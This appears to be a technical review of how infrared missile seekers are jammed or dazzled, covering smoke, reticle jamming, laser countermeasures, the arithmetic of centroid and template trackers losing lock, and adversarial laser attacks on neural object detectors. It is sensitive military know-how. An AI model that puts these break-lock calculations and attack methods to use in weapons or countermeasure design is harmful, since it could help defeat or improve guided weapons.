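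Smoke hides the ship instead of offering the seeker a false target. Before the seeker locks on, smoke can prevent it from finding the ship. After it locks on, smoke interrupts the image, but the seeker may continue towards the ship's last known position, so smoke is most useful together with a decoy or a turn.

Ordinary smoke hides a ship less well from a thermal camera than from the eye, because its particles, roughly half a micrometre across, scatter visible light well but are too small to scatter much infrared. A screen against thermal cameras needs larger particles, or material that absorbs or emits infrared. A cloud that lets through 10% of the ship's radiation also cuts the contrast between ship and sea to 10% of its original value, and a second such cloud behind it cuts the contrast to 1%. A hot cloud also adds its own radiation, which hides the ship further but reveals its approximate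 position.

### How a flickering beam misleads a reticle seeker

A jammer stays on the aircraft, so it can't present a hot object in a different place. It doesn't need to do so against a reticle seeker, which determines direction from timing.

In the basic design that White describes, half of the spinning mask has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half is evenly semi-transparent. The light reaching the detector flickers rapidly while the target's image falls on the spokes and is steady for the rest of the turn. The electronics keep only the rapid flicker, so the target produces one burst of signal per turn of the mask. The timing of the burst within the turn gives the target's direction.

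The jammer imitates the burst at the wrong moment. If its light flickers while the target's image is on the plain half of the mask, the electronics register a burst that seems to come from the opposite side. The tracker adds this false signal to the true one. The true signal can be drawn as an arrow of length S pointing towards the aircraft, and the false signal as an arrow of length J whose direction depends on the timing. When the two are exactly opposed, the sum has the value

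S − J

A positive value points towards the aircraft. Once J exceeds S, the value is negative and the tracker turns away.

The jammer receives no feedback from the missile, so it can't keep its pulses timed for the greatest effect. The false tracking-error vector therefore rotates relative to the true one, and the seeker's aim wobbles around the aircraft. If the jammer is strong enough, the wobble grows into a spiral until the aircraft leaves the seeker's view and the missile loses lock. The jammer then loses most of its influence because its light no longer enters the seeker properly, whereas a decoy stays in view and keeps attracting the missile.

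### Jam-to-signal ratio and the move to lasers

The strength of a jammer relative to its target is the jam-to-signal ratio:

J/S = jammer's power at the detector / target's own power at the detector

Both powers include only the wavelengths the seeker detects. The jammer and the aircraft are the same distance from the seeker, so doubling that distance cuts both powers to a quarter, and the ratio stays the same as long as the beam remains on the seeker. The defender can raise the ratio with a brighter jammer or a cooler aircraft. White applies the same ratio to flares.

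White warns that a jammer with a marginal jamming-to-signal ratio may be worse than none, because when its flashes are in step with the target's signal, they add to it and make the aircraft detectable from further away. In perfectly clear air, a source that appears four times as bright is detectable at twice the distance.

Results from tests with real missiles can also depend on the missile's design. In the early 1970s, testers fired 17 American Redeye missiles at a target drone with a working jammer, and all of them missed. The eighteenth, fired with the jammer off, hit. White explains that the wide misses came from overloading an electronic stage that only the Redeye had. Later missiles of the same general type missed less often and by smaller distances.

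The Redeye already had a conical scan, in which the seeker's view sweeps in a circle around the target. A target far enough off centre is outside the view for part of each sweep, including the moments when a jammer would need to add its false signal. This makes the seeker immune in theory, but some light still scatters into the detector from outside the nominal view, and jamming can disturb the missile's flight enough to make it miss without breaking the seeker's lock. Both effects require far more light than a lamp shining in all directions can supply.

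A directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) solves this by concentrating its light. Light confined to a cone 1° wide is almost 14,000 times as intense as the same power spread all around the aircraft in a band 30° high. A laser can produce an even narrower beam, but efficient lasers at the right wavelengths were hard to build.

A DIRCM's beam, however, has to hit the missile. A lamp can run throughout a flight without any warning of a missile, but a DIRCM needs a warning sensor to detect the missile and report its direction, and a turret to keep the beam on it. If the sensor misses the missile, the aircraft is unprotected, however high the jam-to-signal ratio would have been.

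### The case against dazzling an imaging seeker

An imaging seeker has no such timing signal to disturb, because a pixel's position already gives the direction. Laser countermeasures therefore shifted from misleading the seeker to blinding it. *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* describes the aim as saturating the full image.

White expected missile designers to respond with home-on-jam, in which the missile steers towards the jamming source. He still thought DIRCMs with more powerful lasers might work well against imaging missiles. Caplan (2014), a consultant on infrared countermeasures, was much more pessimistic. *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming* modelled how laser light scatters across the detector array and concluded that usable information remains in the image.

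He first argues that the bright spot rarely fills the field of view, so the aircraft can still be identified from any part the glare doesn't cover.

As the distance to the aircraft shrinks, its image grows faster than the glare spot. Halving the distance quadruples the irradiance, which makes the spot about 1.6 times as wide under the cube-root law, while the image becomes twice as wide. A spot twice as wide as the image at one distance would therefore be slightly narrower than the image at a tenth of that distance. If scatter makes the spot grow faster, as Ritt's measurements suggest it can, the spot would still be about a quarter wider than the image at the shorter distance. At long range, the glare can hide the aircraft's small image entirely.

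Whether the spot could fill the whole frame is less certain than Caplan suggests. He shows an image taken with 10 microwatts per square centimetre on the array and says that the energy at the beam's centre is close to the damage limit. These statements are hard to reconcile, since one silicon sensor in Ritt's list withstood more than a billion times that intensity before damage. The 10-microwatt figure can hardly be the peak unless infrared arrays are vastly more fragile than that sensor. Wang and colleagues filled the whole frame without damaging their cameras, but supplying enough light is far easier in a laboratory than from an aircraft. How much of the frame a beam fills also depends on how strongly the seeker's lens scatters light.

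Caplan's second argument holds even if the aircraft is completely hidden. The glare dims with distance from its centre, so the brightness gradient points back to the laser. Because the laser is on the aircraft, the seeker can follow the glare to its target, and the aircraft can't leave the seeker's field of view while keeping the beam on the seeker.

There is no slope inside the saturated area, but the centre of a round white patch is easy to find from its rim alone. This method fails only if the whole frame is saturated or the patch's shape is badly distorted. Against a steady beam, this is the stronger of the two arguments because it doesn't require the seeker to recognize anything.

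The third argument is that a defender can learn less about an imaging seeker than about a reticle seeker. A reticle seeker's weaknesses are built into its optics, so engineers who obtain one can study them and design a jammer to match. An imaging seeker's behaviour depends on software that its owner can replace after the missile enters service, and Caplan considers it practically impossible to know the algorithms in advance.

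Outsiders don't know the seeker's software, so they also don't know whether it includes a working home-on-jam mode or can recognize an aircraft from a wingtip. Caplan shows that the image contains information needed for tracking, but he doesn't show a seeker using it. His title says that imaging seekers "may be" very resistant, which fits the evidence better than the firmer claim in his text that current systems can't jam them.

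Caplan also doubts that more powerful jammers would solve the problem. A laser strong enough to destroy the detector would be closer to a directed-energy weapon than to a jammer, and few designers may want to put one on an aircraft. He suggests other approaches, such as designing aircraft to emit less heat.

### False targets instead of glare

In *The effectiveness of amplitude modulation on the laser dazzling*, a Belgian group (Lewis, Struyve and colleagues, 2022) interrupted a dazzling laser repeatedly instead of leaving it on. They used mirrors to combine the beam with a representative target, simulating a distant dazzled scene for a mid-wave infrared imager. They concluded that intermittent dazzle could make a directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) more effective.

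Intermittent laser light gives the seeker a clean view whenever the laser is off, so a program could take the aircraft's shape from the clean frames and its position from the dazzled ones. Intermittent light is more promising if it upsets something that adapts slowly, such as the automatic exposure or a stored picture of the target, because then the clean frames may not be usable either. How much it helps depends on the seeker's software, as Caplan's third argument implies.

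Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023) address home-on-jam in *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*. They accept that ordinary dazzle reveals the laser through its simple brightness profile, and they propose leaving the real target partly visible and deceiving the seeker with false targets.

In one experiment, researchers illuminated a 3–5 µm thermal imager with a quantum cascade laser, a semiconductor laser that emits in the infrared. The laser's peak wavelength was 4.6 µm, within the imager's band. They projected silhouettes of aerial targets onto the imager where the laser spot appeared, and varied the beam in space and time. They measured the effect with template matching that tolerates changes in target size, and compared several measures of similarity between template and image. They call the results promising and report that multiple targets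 and a changing beam contributed to the effect.

Template matching is a good first test because its failures are easy to interpret. If the true target's similarity score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the tracker may still follow it as the best match. If a false silhouette scores 0.8 at the same time, the tracker switches to the silhouette. Dazzle can therefore mislead the tracker without erasing the target, as long as it adds something that matches better. The false edges in the 2024 carbon dioxide laser experiment partly support this.

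A changing pattern also weakens home-on-jam. To steer towards a jammer, the software must recognize the jamming and then locate its centre. Both are easy with a single round patch, but several irregular patches that change from frame to frame make the jamming harder to recognize and its centre harder to locate precisely.

The geometry still favours Caplan, however. Whatever shapes the laser produces, the light comes from the aircraft. If the false targets appear close to the laser spot, a missile that follows one of them is flying roughly towards the aircraft, and averaging the target's position over several frames may bring the missile closer still. A flare avoids this problem by moving away from the aircraft. False targets from an onboard laser would have to appear well off to one side, or disturb the missile's steering so much that it misses.

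Producing recognizable shapes from a distance also seems difficult. A lens places light on the array according to its angle of arrival, so a silhouette requires light from a range of angles. A laser opening 10 cm wide spans only 0.1 milliradians at 1 km. If an array of 128 by 128 pixels has a field of view 4° wide, each pixel covers about five times that angle, so the opening appears as a single point. Any larger pattern must come from light leaving the aircraft at several places, or from scatter and reflections in the seeker's own optics, which the jammer has little control over. A laboratory can use shared optics to put a silhouette straight into the picture, which is a valid test of the software but doesn't show whether a jammer could produce the silhouette from a distance.

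Template scores also don't measure break-lock. After low scores in some frames, the tracker may lose the target entirely or find it again a few frames later. Determining which happens requires a complete tracking program and, preferably, a missile whose view changes as it steers. The result doesn't apply directly to long-wave seekers, for which 4.6 µm is out-of-band, or to neural networks, which may respond to quite different features of the false targets.

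Caplan has the better case when a steady laser leaves part of the frame unsaturated. Lewis and colleagues show that his argument doesn't automatically extend to changing light, because a seeker must interpret the image correctly to use the information left in it. Both can be right, since the experiment tests that interpretation and Caplan's strongest argument is about where the beam comes from.

Research has continued with seekers that use machine learning. *DAP2204*, a project at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, aims to find the laser properties needed to counter an in-band thermal imager. Lewis is its researcher, and it is planned to run from June 2022 to June 2026. Its stated targets include seekers with "advanced artificial intelligence and machine vision tracking algorithms". The project uses a surrogate mid-wave seeker, so the researchers know the software they are testing, but it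 is not the software of an opponent's missile.

Combining lasers with decoys may be more practical than using a laser alone. A flare is separated from the target, unlike an onboard beam, and the beam can hide features that would help the seeker reject the flare. White expected that countering imaging missiles would require such combinations. Westlake cites an estimate that DIRCMs and flares together defeat an incoming anti-ship missile with a probability of 85%, although DIRCMs alone are ineffective against these missiles. Like the estimates for decoys alone, this figure depends heavily on which seekers are assumed. Badly timed laser light could also guide a home-on-jam seeker back to the ship just as the decoy begins to draw it away.

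Machine learning is now also used to time these countermeasures. *Intelligent decision-making of airborne terminal infrared composite jamming* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, to coordinate an aircraft's flares and directed laser jamming. It reports better aircraft survival, larger miss distances and more efficient use of resources than with preset rules or two other learning methods. Such a program needs a simulated missile to practise against, and it learns to exploit that missile's weaknesses. If the simulated seeker lacks home-on-jam or rejects flares poorly, the program may learn a tactic that fails against a better seeker.

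## How centroid, contrast and template trackers lose a target

An imaging seeker reduces each frame to a single aim point, and the rule it uses determines which disturbances can mislead it. A missile may use several rules in succession. *Dazzling Evaluation of High-repetition-rate CO2 Pulsed Laser on Infrared Imaging Systems* (2024), the preprint of the carbon dioxide laser experiment mentioned earlier, describes a typical order. The seeker follows a bright point at long range, then matches images, then uses a centroid or correlation tracker, and finally follows a local part of the image when the target is close. The effect of a flare or laser therefore depends partly on when it appears.

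### The centroid tracker

A centroid tracker takes the pixels inside a small window, called the tracking gate, and calculates their average position, weighted by brightness:

x_c = Σ xᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

Here xᵢ is the horizontal position of a pixel and Iᵢ is its brightness above the background. The tracker does the same calculation for the vertical direction to get the aim point, then centres the next frame's gate on it.

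Suppose an aircraft at pixel 50 has a summed signal of 100, and a flare at pixel 60 has a summed signal of 900. The centroid is (100 × 50 + 900 × 60) / 1,000 = 59, so the tracker aims one pixel from the flare and nine from the aircraft.

A gate that reaches 5 pixels to either side of pixel 50 excludes the flare at pixel 60, so the aim point stays on the aircraft. But a flare starts at the aircraft, and the gate can't exclude it while they are close together. In the table below, the aircraft stays at pixel 50 and the flare moves away by 2 pixels per frame.

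| Frame | Gate | Flare | Aim point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0–55.0 | 52 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 46.8–56.8 | 54 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 48.6–58.6 | 56 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 50.4–60.4 | 58 | 58.0 |

By the fourth frame, the gate has followed the flare so far that the aircraft is outside it, which is called break-lock. A flare moving 6 pixels per frame would have been outside the gate in the first frame and had no effect. A flare that became bright only after passing pixel 55 would also have had no effect. This is why White's conditions for a flare include brightening early and not moving away too fast.

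A narrower gate would exclude the flare sooner, but the gate has to contain the whole target, which grows in the image as the missile approaches. The tracker in the US patent *Dual mode video tracker* sizes its gate from the detected edges of the target. If a flare touches the aircraft in the image, such a tracker may use the outer edges of the pair and enlarge the gate to include both.

Saturation limits how far a small flare can shift the centroid, because no pixel can read above its maximum. Some trackers go further and set every pixel above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, so only area affects the centroid. If the aircraft covers 40 pixels and the flare 10, the centroid is then at pixel 52 instead of 59. This helps less against a large burning cloud or a laser spot, because both cover many pixels.

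The threshold introduces a weakness of its own. Chauhan, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Auto-video Tracking System*, describe one that adapts to the scene:

V_th = V_ave + N (V_peak − V_ave)

V_ave is the average brightness in the gate, V_peak is the highest brightness, and N is a setting between 0.1 and 0.9. With an average of 90, a peak of 150 and N = 0.5, the threshold is 120, and a target with a brightness of 140 passes. If a laser spot raises the peak to 255, the threshold rises to at least 172, and the target disappears from the thresholded image even though its pixels haven't changed. With N = 0.2, the threshold would be 123 and the target would remain, but the threshold in clean frames would be only 102, letting through more of the background. Chauhan and colleagues also limit how much the threshold can change between frames, which would delay the loss but not prevent it if the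 light persisted.

A centroid tracker also fails when light covers the scene evenly. Chauhan and colleagues say that it needs a contrast of at least 5%. Their measure of contrast is based mainly on the difference between the target's and the background's brightness, divided by their sum. In the earlier example, the target releases 1,200 electrons per pixel and the background 1,000, so this brightness term is about 9%. A veil of light that adds 9,000 electrons per pixel reduces it to 1%. The signal-to-noise ratio drops from about 6 to 2, which Chauhan and colleagues consider barely enough for centroid or correlation tracking. A tracker that relies on edges needs a ratio of 4, so it would fail under a weaker veil. These limits are rules of thumb for video trackers in general. Chauhan and colleagues list robustness against countermeasures as a criterion for evaluating trackers, but they don't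 test it.

### The contrast box

The contrast box is the filter that Westlake describes as the first step in finding ships. It needs no brightness threshold, and its score compares the inner rectangle, or target window, with the ring around it, the background window:

C = ((μ_T − μ_B)² + σ_T²) / σ_B

where μ_T and μ_B are the average brightness in the target and background windows, and σ_T and σ_B are the standard deviations, which measure how much the brightness varies within each window. The output is a map of scores, and the highest ones mark the candidates. Because the difference is squared, a ship colder than the sea scores as well as one that is equally far above the sea's brightness.

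A ship with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, against a sea with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, has a score of (20² + 10²) / 5 = 100. If the inner window were twice as wide and twice as high as the ship, three-quarters of it would be sea, and the score would fall to about 29.

A uniform increase in brightness adds noise but otherwise cancels out of the formula. If the camera halves its gain, however, every score in the frame also halves. The ship is still the best candidate, but its score may fall below a fixed minimum.

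A bright spot beside the ship is more harmful. If it falls within the background window and raises the average there to 110 and the standard deviation to 40, the ship's score drops from 100 to 5, although no light has fallen on the ship. A decoy can also outscore the ship. A cloud that fills the inner window with an average brightness of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 2,080 against the original sea background. The contrast box then selects the decoy, leaving the later checks of shape and brightness to reject it.

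If both windows are completely saturated, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The program needs a separate rule for this case, and a badly chosen one could make it treat an area with no information as a candidate.

### Template matching

To compare its stored picture of the target with the image, a template tracker usually calculates the normalized cross-correlation:

N = Σ (G − μ_G)(S − μ_S) / √(Σ (G − μ_G)² · Σ (S − μ_S)²)

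G represents the template's pixel values, S represents those of the same-sized image patch compared with it, and μ_G and μ_S are their means. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match.

In normalized cross-correlation, subtracting the averages removes any brightness added equally to all pixels. If the camera's gain multiplies all the image values by a positive number, that number appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The measure therefore compensates exactly for a linear change of gain and offset, as lecture slides by Collins at Penn State University state. It takes more computation than plain correlation, but *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation* describes it as the preferred form for template matching and shows how to speed it up with precomputed sums.

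This tolerance no longer holds when the change differs from pixel to pixel. The table shows a five-pixel template with values 10, 20, 50, 20 and 10, in a camera whose maximum output is 255.

| Change to the image | Pixel values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, plus 100 | 120, 140, 200, 140, 120 | 1.00 |
| Doubled, plus 200 | 220, 240, 255, 240, 220 | 0.91 |
| Doubled, plus 230 | 250, 255, 255, 255, 250 | 0.67 |
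| Doubled, plus 250 | 255, 255, 255, 255, 255 | Undefined |
| Middle pixel hidden | 10, 20, 10, 20, 10 | −0.11 |
| Last pixel lit by glare | 10, 20, 50, 20, 90 | 0.06 |

Clipping lowers the score gradually at first because the remaining pattern still resembles the template, and the pattern disappears only when every pixel is saturated. In this example, hiding the brightest pixel or adding a single bright one does far more damage than adding 200 to the whole row. One pixel matters much less in a real template with hundreds of pixels, but a streak or the rim of a laser spot can cover a large share of them.

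Many trackers first reduce both pictures to their edges, which removes smooth haze but also turns the rim of a saturated spot into an outline. The edge filter in the carbon dioxide laser experiment discards short or weak edges as noise. The rim of a laser spot is usually long and strong, so the filter would keep it.

The template also has to change during the approach, because the target grows and turns in the image. Trackers often do this by blending a little of each new frame into the template. If each frame contributes 10%, the original template accounts for only about 35% of the blend after ten frames. When those frames contain glare, the template gradually becomes a picture of the glare, and the correlation recovers even as the target is lost. A slower update protects the template but can't keep up with a turning target. Ahmed's *Adaptive edge enhanced correlation based robust and real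 time visual tracking framework* lists template drift and a badly chosen initial template among the known problems of traditional correlation trackers, and proposes adjusting the rectangle around the best match.

### Experiments with dazzled cameras

An early test of pattern recognition under laser light produced both of the errors a tracker can make. In *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras by means of pattern recognition*, Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues (2007) pointed a black-and-white CCD television camera at a board of simple shapes and dazzled the camera with a nanosecond-pulsed green laser. They varied the pulse energy, the pulse rate and the position of the shapes relative to the laser spot. Their program extracted edges, looked for areas similar to a reference symbol and measured the similarity by correlation.

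The laser light created many false edges that resembled the reference symbol, so the program missed symbols that were present and reported many that weren't. False reports are arguably the more serious error for a seeker, because it steers towards a convincing false match but can wait for a better frame if it finds nothing. Lewis and colleagues later tried to produce false matches deliberately.

Ritt and Eberle (2017), in *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*, say this line of work uses the letters N, H, E, U and V as symbols. Their own test used triangles pointing in four directions, arranged in rings around a laser at the center of a board about 5 m from the camera. A template-matching program had to find each triangle and determine its direction. They counted a ring as obscured at the light level where the program got only 75% of its triangles right.

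When the camera had no active protection, triangles at the same angle from the laser became unreadable at very similar light levels, whether they were 0.2° or 0.5° across. Over this range, distance from the laser spot mattered much more than size. The program couldn't reliably match the smallest triangles, which were 0.1° across, probably because the board was slightly out of focus.

Ritt and Eberle required a correlation of 0.8 in clean images but lowered the threshold to 0.5 in dazzled ones so that the program would still find partly spoiled triangles. The lower threshold also let in false matches, which they removed by comparing the results with a map of the triangles made from a clean image. This is reasonable for measuring how much information survives, but a seeker would do worse because it has no such map. It must either accept more false matches or keep the higher threshold and lose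 the target sooner.

*Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* extended these tests to a thermal camera. Zheng and colleagues placed the laser 50.8 m from an uncooled long-wave camera and fired 100 pulses per second at it for one second at a time. They varied the power with filters, then ran edge extraction and normalized cross-correlation on the images. The two targets were 1.1 m and 1.7 m from the centre of the laser spot.

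| Distance from spot centre | Matching failed from | Correlation counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 0.4 mW | 0.467 or less |
| 1.7 m | 1.5 mW | 0.542 or less |

Zheng and colleagues define the distances in the table as the separation between the target and the centre of the laser spot. These are easy to misread as ranges because they explain that a more distant target needs more power, as the beam scatters and weakens on the way. But the distance between the laser and the camera was fixed. A likelier explanation is that the glare fades outwards, so it takes a stronger beam to spoil the picture further from the centre.

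The numbers fit this explanation well. The second target was 1.55 times as far from the spot as the first, and making the matching fail took 3.75 times the power. Under the cube-root law for saturated spots, a spot 1.55 times as wide requires about 3.7 times the power. Two points can't confirm a law, though, and the filters allowed only certain power levels, so the agreement may be partly luck. The agreement is still interesting because the cube-root law was based on measurements from other types of camera.

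The correlation limits, 0.467 for the target near the laser spot and 0.542 for the other, are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. Zheng and colleagues chose them after seeing the matching results, judging by eye whether the target was still recognizable. As a result, a correlation of 0.5 counts as successful tracking for the target near the spot but as failure for the other. A seeker would need a rule set in advance, and using a single limit for both targets could change the laser power at which tracking of each one fails.

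Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to images from a camera that a laser had permanently damaged, leaving a quarter of the picture black. They again chose separate limits for near and far targets, 0.449 and 0.481. They suggest the method would also work for continuous lasers, since these saturate pixels too, but they tested only a pulsed one. Both target positions were in a fixed scene, so the experiment doesn't show how often a tracker would recover the target once the camera or target moved.

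### Warning signs and coasting

A tracker can often detect that its result has become unreliable. Chauhan and colleagues suggest measuring confidence in a correlation tracker by the percentage of matching. For a centroid tracker, they use the contrast between target and background and the target's growth from frame to frame.

Contrast is a poor warning sign against flares, and growth in the target's apparent size is more useful. In the moving-gate example, the flare made the object in the gate ten times as bright, so contrast rose just as the tracker began to follow the wrong object. A missile 3 km away and closing at 600 m per second gets 12 m closer between frames at 50 frames per second, so the target should appear only about 0.4% larger each time. If the bright area suddenly doubles in width, something else has probably entered the gate.

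A falling correlation peak is a good sign of clipping or a hidden target, but a high peak doesn't prove that the tracker has the right object. In Durécu and colleagues' work, false edges matched the reference symbol, and a drifting template can match glare. A program can also check for a second peak almost as high as the best one, or for a best match that has jumped farther than the target could have moved.

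When confidence is low, the tracker can switch to prediction, also known as coasting. It ignores the doubtful measurement and moves the gate along the target's expected path:

x_pred = x_last + v · n

Here x_last is the last reliable position, v is the estimated movement per frame and n is the number of frames since then. A target last seen at pixel 50 and moving 3 pixels per frame should be at pixel 80 after ten frames. If the light is gone by then, the tracker searches around pixel 80 and resumes normal tracking.

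The camera also has to keep turning when the tracker loses the target. Chauhan and colleagues calculate that an aircraft crossing at the speed of sound 2 km away moves 6 m in the 20 milliseconds between images, or 30 pixels for a typical thermal camera. If the camera stopped, the aircraft would leave a gate of ±5 pixels before the next image.

Small errors in the estimated movement add up. An error of half a pixel per frame becomes 5 pixels after ten frames, which puts the target at the edge of the same gate. If the target begins to turn, the error grows with the square of time. At an unexpected acceleration of 0.2 pixels per frame per frame, the target is 10 pixels from the predicted position after ten frames and 40 pixels after twenty. The tracker can widen its gate to allow for this, but a wider gate is more likely to contain the flare it was meant to exclude.

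Trackers are hard to evaluate when glare hides the target. Chauhan and colleagues measure the share of frames with a visible target in which the tracker follows it successfully. If testers leave out the frames in which glare hides the target, a tracker can score perfectly by following it before and after the gap. If they include those frames, the score also depends on how well the tracker coasts. Testers therefore have to decide before the trial whether a target behind glare counts as visible.

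Ten frames last only a fifth of a second at 50 frames per second. Coasting can keep the track through a brief flash or a puff of smoke, but if a laser stays on the seeker for several seconds, the predicted position will usually stop being useful before the laser goes off, especially if the target turns. The tracker then has to search a wider area for the target or, as Caplan suggested, steer towards the glare.

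## Neural detectors and trackers under laser light

A single formula gives how far a bright spot shifts a centroid tracker's aim point. A neural detector has millions of weights, so nobody can do the same calculation by hand, but its individual operations are simple. Following a dazzled frame through them shows where the detector can miss a target, report a false one, misplace a box or assign the wrong class.

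### A dazzled frame inside a detector

The dazzled pixel values go straight to the detector unless another program repairs the image first, as Peng and colleagues' restoration network tries to do. The detector first normalizes the values, meaning it rescales them to the range used in training. For an ordinary camera with values from 0 to 255, it may divide by 255. Many thermal cameras produce values up to 16,383, and one simple way to fit these into the 0 to 255 range is to rescale each frame so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest 255.

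If a thermal scene spans values from 3,000 to 4,000 and a ship differs from the sea by 100, stretching the scene to 256 levels makes that difference about 25 levels. If a laser spot drives a few pixels to 16,383, the difference shrinks to about 2 levels, and the ship almost disappears from the network's input even though no laser light has fallen on it. A program can avoid this by ignoring the brightest 1% of pixels when it sets the scale, but only if the spot covers less than 1% of the frame.

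The first layers of the network respond mostly to edges and small patches of colour. A typical edge filter takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and subtracts the sum of the left-hand column from the sum of the right-hand one. Where sea of brightness 100 meets a ship of brightness 120, the output is 3 × 20 = 60. Uniform glare that adds 50 to every pixel doesn't change this output. At the rim of a saturated spot, however, the brightness jumps from 100 to 255 and the output is 3 × 155 = 465, while inside the spot it is zero. Later layers therefore receive a blank disk with an outline almost eight times as strong as the ship's.

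Other filters respond to brightness, so a veil changes their output. Many detectors, including YOLOv3, correct such outputs with averages stored during training. Unlike normalized cross-correlation, this correction may not cancel a uniform veil, and a strong veil can produce values that never occurred in training.

Each further layer combines information from a larger area. After ten layers of 3-by-3 filters, one output value depends on 21 by 21 pixels, and the area grows faster if the network shrinks the picture between layers. This wider context may help the network recognize a ship from its bow and wake while glare hides the rest, but it can also cause errors because glare beside the ship affects the values used to recognize it.

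To score a detection, many programs multiply YOLOv3's confidence that a box contains an object by its estimated probability for the class. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, a ship scores 0.72. If veiling glare lowers them to 0.7 and 0.6, the score falls to 0.42, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 misses the ship. False edges can raise the score of an empty patch of sea above the threshold. The network assigns the wrong class when it still detects an object but the glare has hidden or discoloured the details that distinguish one type from another.

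The network calculates the position of the box from the same features. If glare hides 40 pixels at one end of a ship 100 pixels long, the network may draw its box around the other 60. The overlap is 0.6, so testers count the detection as correct even though its centre is 20 pixels off. If the glare hides 60 pixels, the overlap is 0.4 and testers count the detection as a failure, although a missile aimed at the middle of that box would still hit the ship.

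Duplicate removal can then delete a correct box. Suppose the ship's box scores 0.7, and a larger box around both the ship and the laser spot scores 0.8. If the two overlap enough, the program keeps only the larger one. A small change in either score can reverse the choice, so the aim point may jump between frames even if the glare barely changes.

### Covered targets and altered ones

Researchers have compared YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN under laser interference using the occlusion rate (the share of the target that the light covers) and the similarity between the target's dazzled and normal appearance. They also proposed a way to mark the image area where laser light affects detection. Unlike YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN works in two stages. It first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. If glare keeps the first stage from proposing the target's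 region, the second stage cannot classify the target.

The two measures capture different kinds of damage. A spot over the middle of a ship gives a high occlusion rate but leaves the visible parts unchanged, while a thin veil changes how the whole ship looks without completely covering any of it. Camera experiments usually count saturated pixels across the frame, which can miss both kinds of damage. Ten thousand saturated pixels in an empty corner may not affect detection at all, but 500 can completely hide a small drone.

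The occlusion rate gives every part of the target equal weight, but a network may not. If a detector identifies ships mainly by their superstructure, covering that tenth of the ship could impair detection more than covering half the hull. Training images and confidence thresholds also affect the outcome, so a ranking of the two detectors on one data set might not hold on another. Some researchers use a network such as YOLOv5 to grade the dazzle itself, but a high grade doesn't mean that a detector has lost the target.

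*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, reports a small experiment in which a detector under laser light missed a real target and reported a false one in the same image. The researchers placed a stop sign 10 m from an inexpensive wide-angle colour camera and aimed a commercial laser rangefinder into the lens from directly below the sign. They had not adapted the beam to the detector, which belonged to the same family as Faster R-CNN. They repeated the test with the camera's high dynamic range (HDR) mode, which combines long and short exposures to keep detail in bright areas. The table gives the detector's confidence.

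| Object | Laser off | Laser on | Laser on, HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
| Reference stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building labelled as a train | Not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

The missing sign is easy to explain because the laser saturated much of the red channel around it. The false train detection is more troubling because its confidence of 0.99 is too high for any sensible threshold to remove, and it persisted in HDR mode even though the detector found the sign again. The reference sign kept its score throughout, so the laser hadn't disabled the detector as a whole. This test used one scene and one camera, so it shows that ordinary dazzle can cause confident false detections but not how often it does.

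### Light patterns fitted to a network

The rangefinder's beam was ordinary dazzle. Security researchers more often use a computer to search for a pattern of light that makes a given network fail. Success proves that the network has a weakness that light can exploit through a real lens. The success rate applies to the pattern that the search found, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary beam would perform.

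*Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, from Ben-Gurion University, describes a search for stripe patterns that mislead a neural network when a flickering laser produces them in a rolling-shutter camera's image. In the physical test, a 0.92-megapixel laptop camera viewed a coffee mug in a dark room, with a small red laser beside the mug. ResNet50, a network that assigns a whole image to one of 1,000 classes, chose something other than "coffee mug" in 85% of 254 trials. A stronger version of the pattern raised this to nearly 98%.

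ResNet50 labels whole images and has no output for "nothing there". It must therefore label even a badly striped picture, and any wrong label counts as a success for the laser. A detector given the same picture might find nothing, or might still find the mug. The 254 trials used one mug and one camera, so they are better evidence of how reliably the effect repeats than of how widely it applies. Without a comparison against randomly placed stripes, it is unclear how much of the 85% came from the search and how much from spoiling the picture.

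*Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (Stein and Stern, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, already reported the 254 trials and the 85%. For simulations with the same number of laser pulses, the earlier version gives an average success rate of 90% over objects filling 15% to 90% of the view, while the later article reports that the pattern fooled the classifier in every case. The 90% figure is safer because it is an average over several attempts on each image.

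In both versions' simulations, a mug filling about 85% of the view was also easier to attack than one filling about 40%, probably because the stripes cross the whole picture and a small object can fit between them. If this also holds for detectors, getting closer would help a seeker less against stripes than against a single glare spot, since the target eventually appears larger than the spot.

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors against a laser combined with a specially printed patch in view of a vehicle's camera. The patch is meant to be harmless until a laser stripe crosses it in the image. The detector should then miss a real object, report a false one or give an object the wrong class and box. In simulations on two collections of driving images, these three attacks succeeded in about 95% to 97% of cases against YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The average success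 rate against eight classifiers was 83%.

Much of this success came from fitting the patch and the light to each other. In a comparison on two of the networks, attacks using a patch made by an older method succeeded only 15% of the time on average. An attack counted as successful only if the network also gave the right answer with the laser off, so that figure isn't a pure measure of ordinary dazzle. Stripes can also do harm without a patch. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier rolling-shutter attack by Köhler and colleagues as blocking object detection at random.

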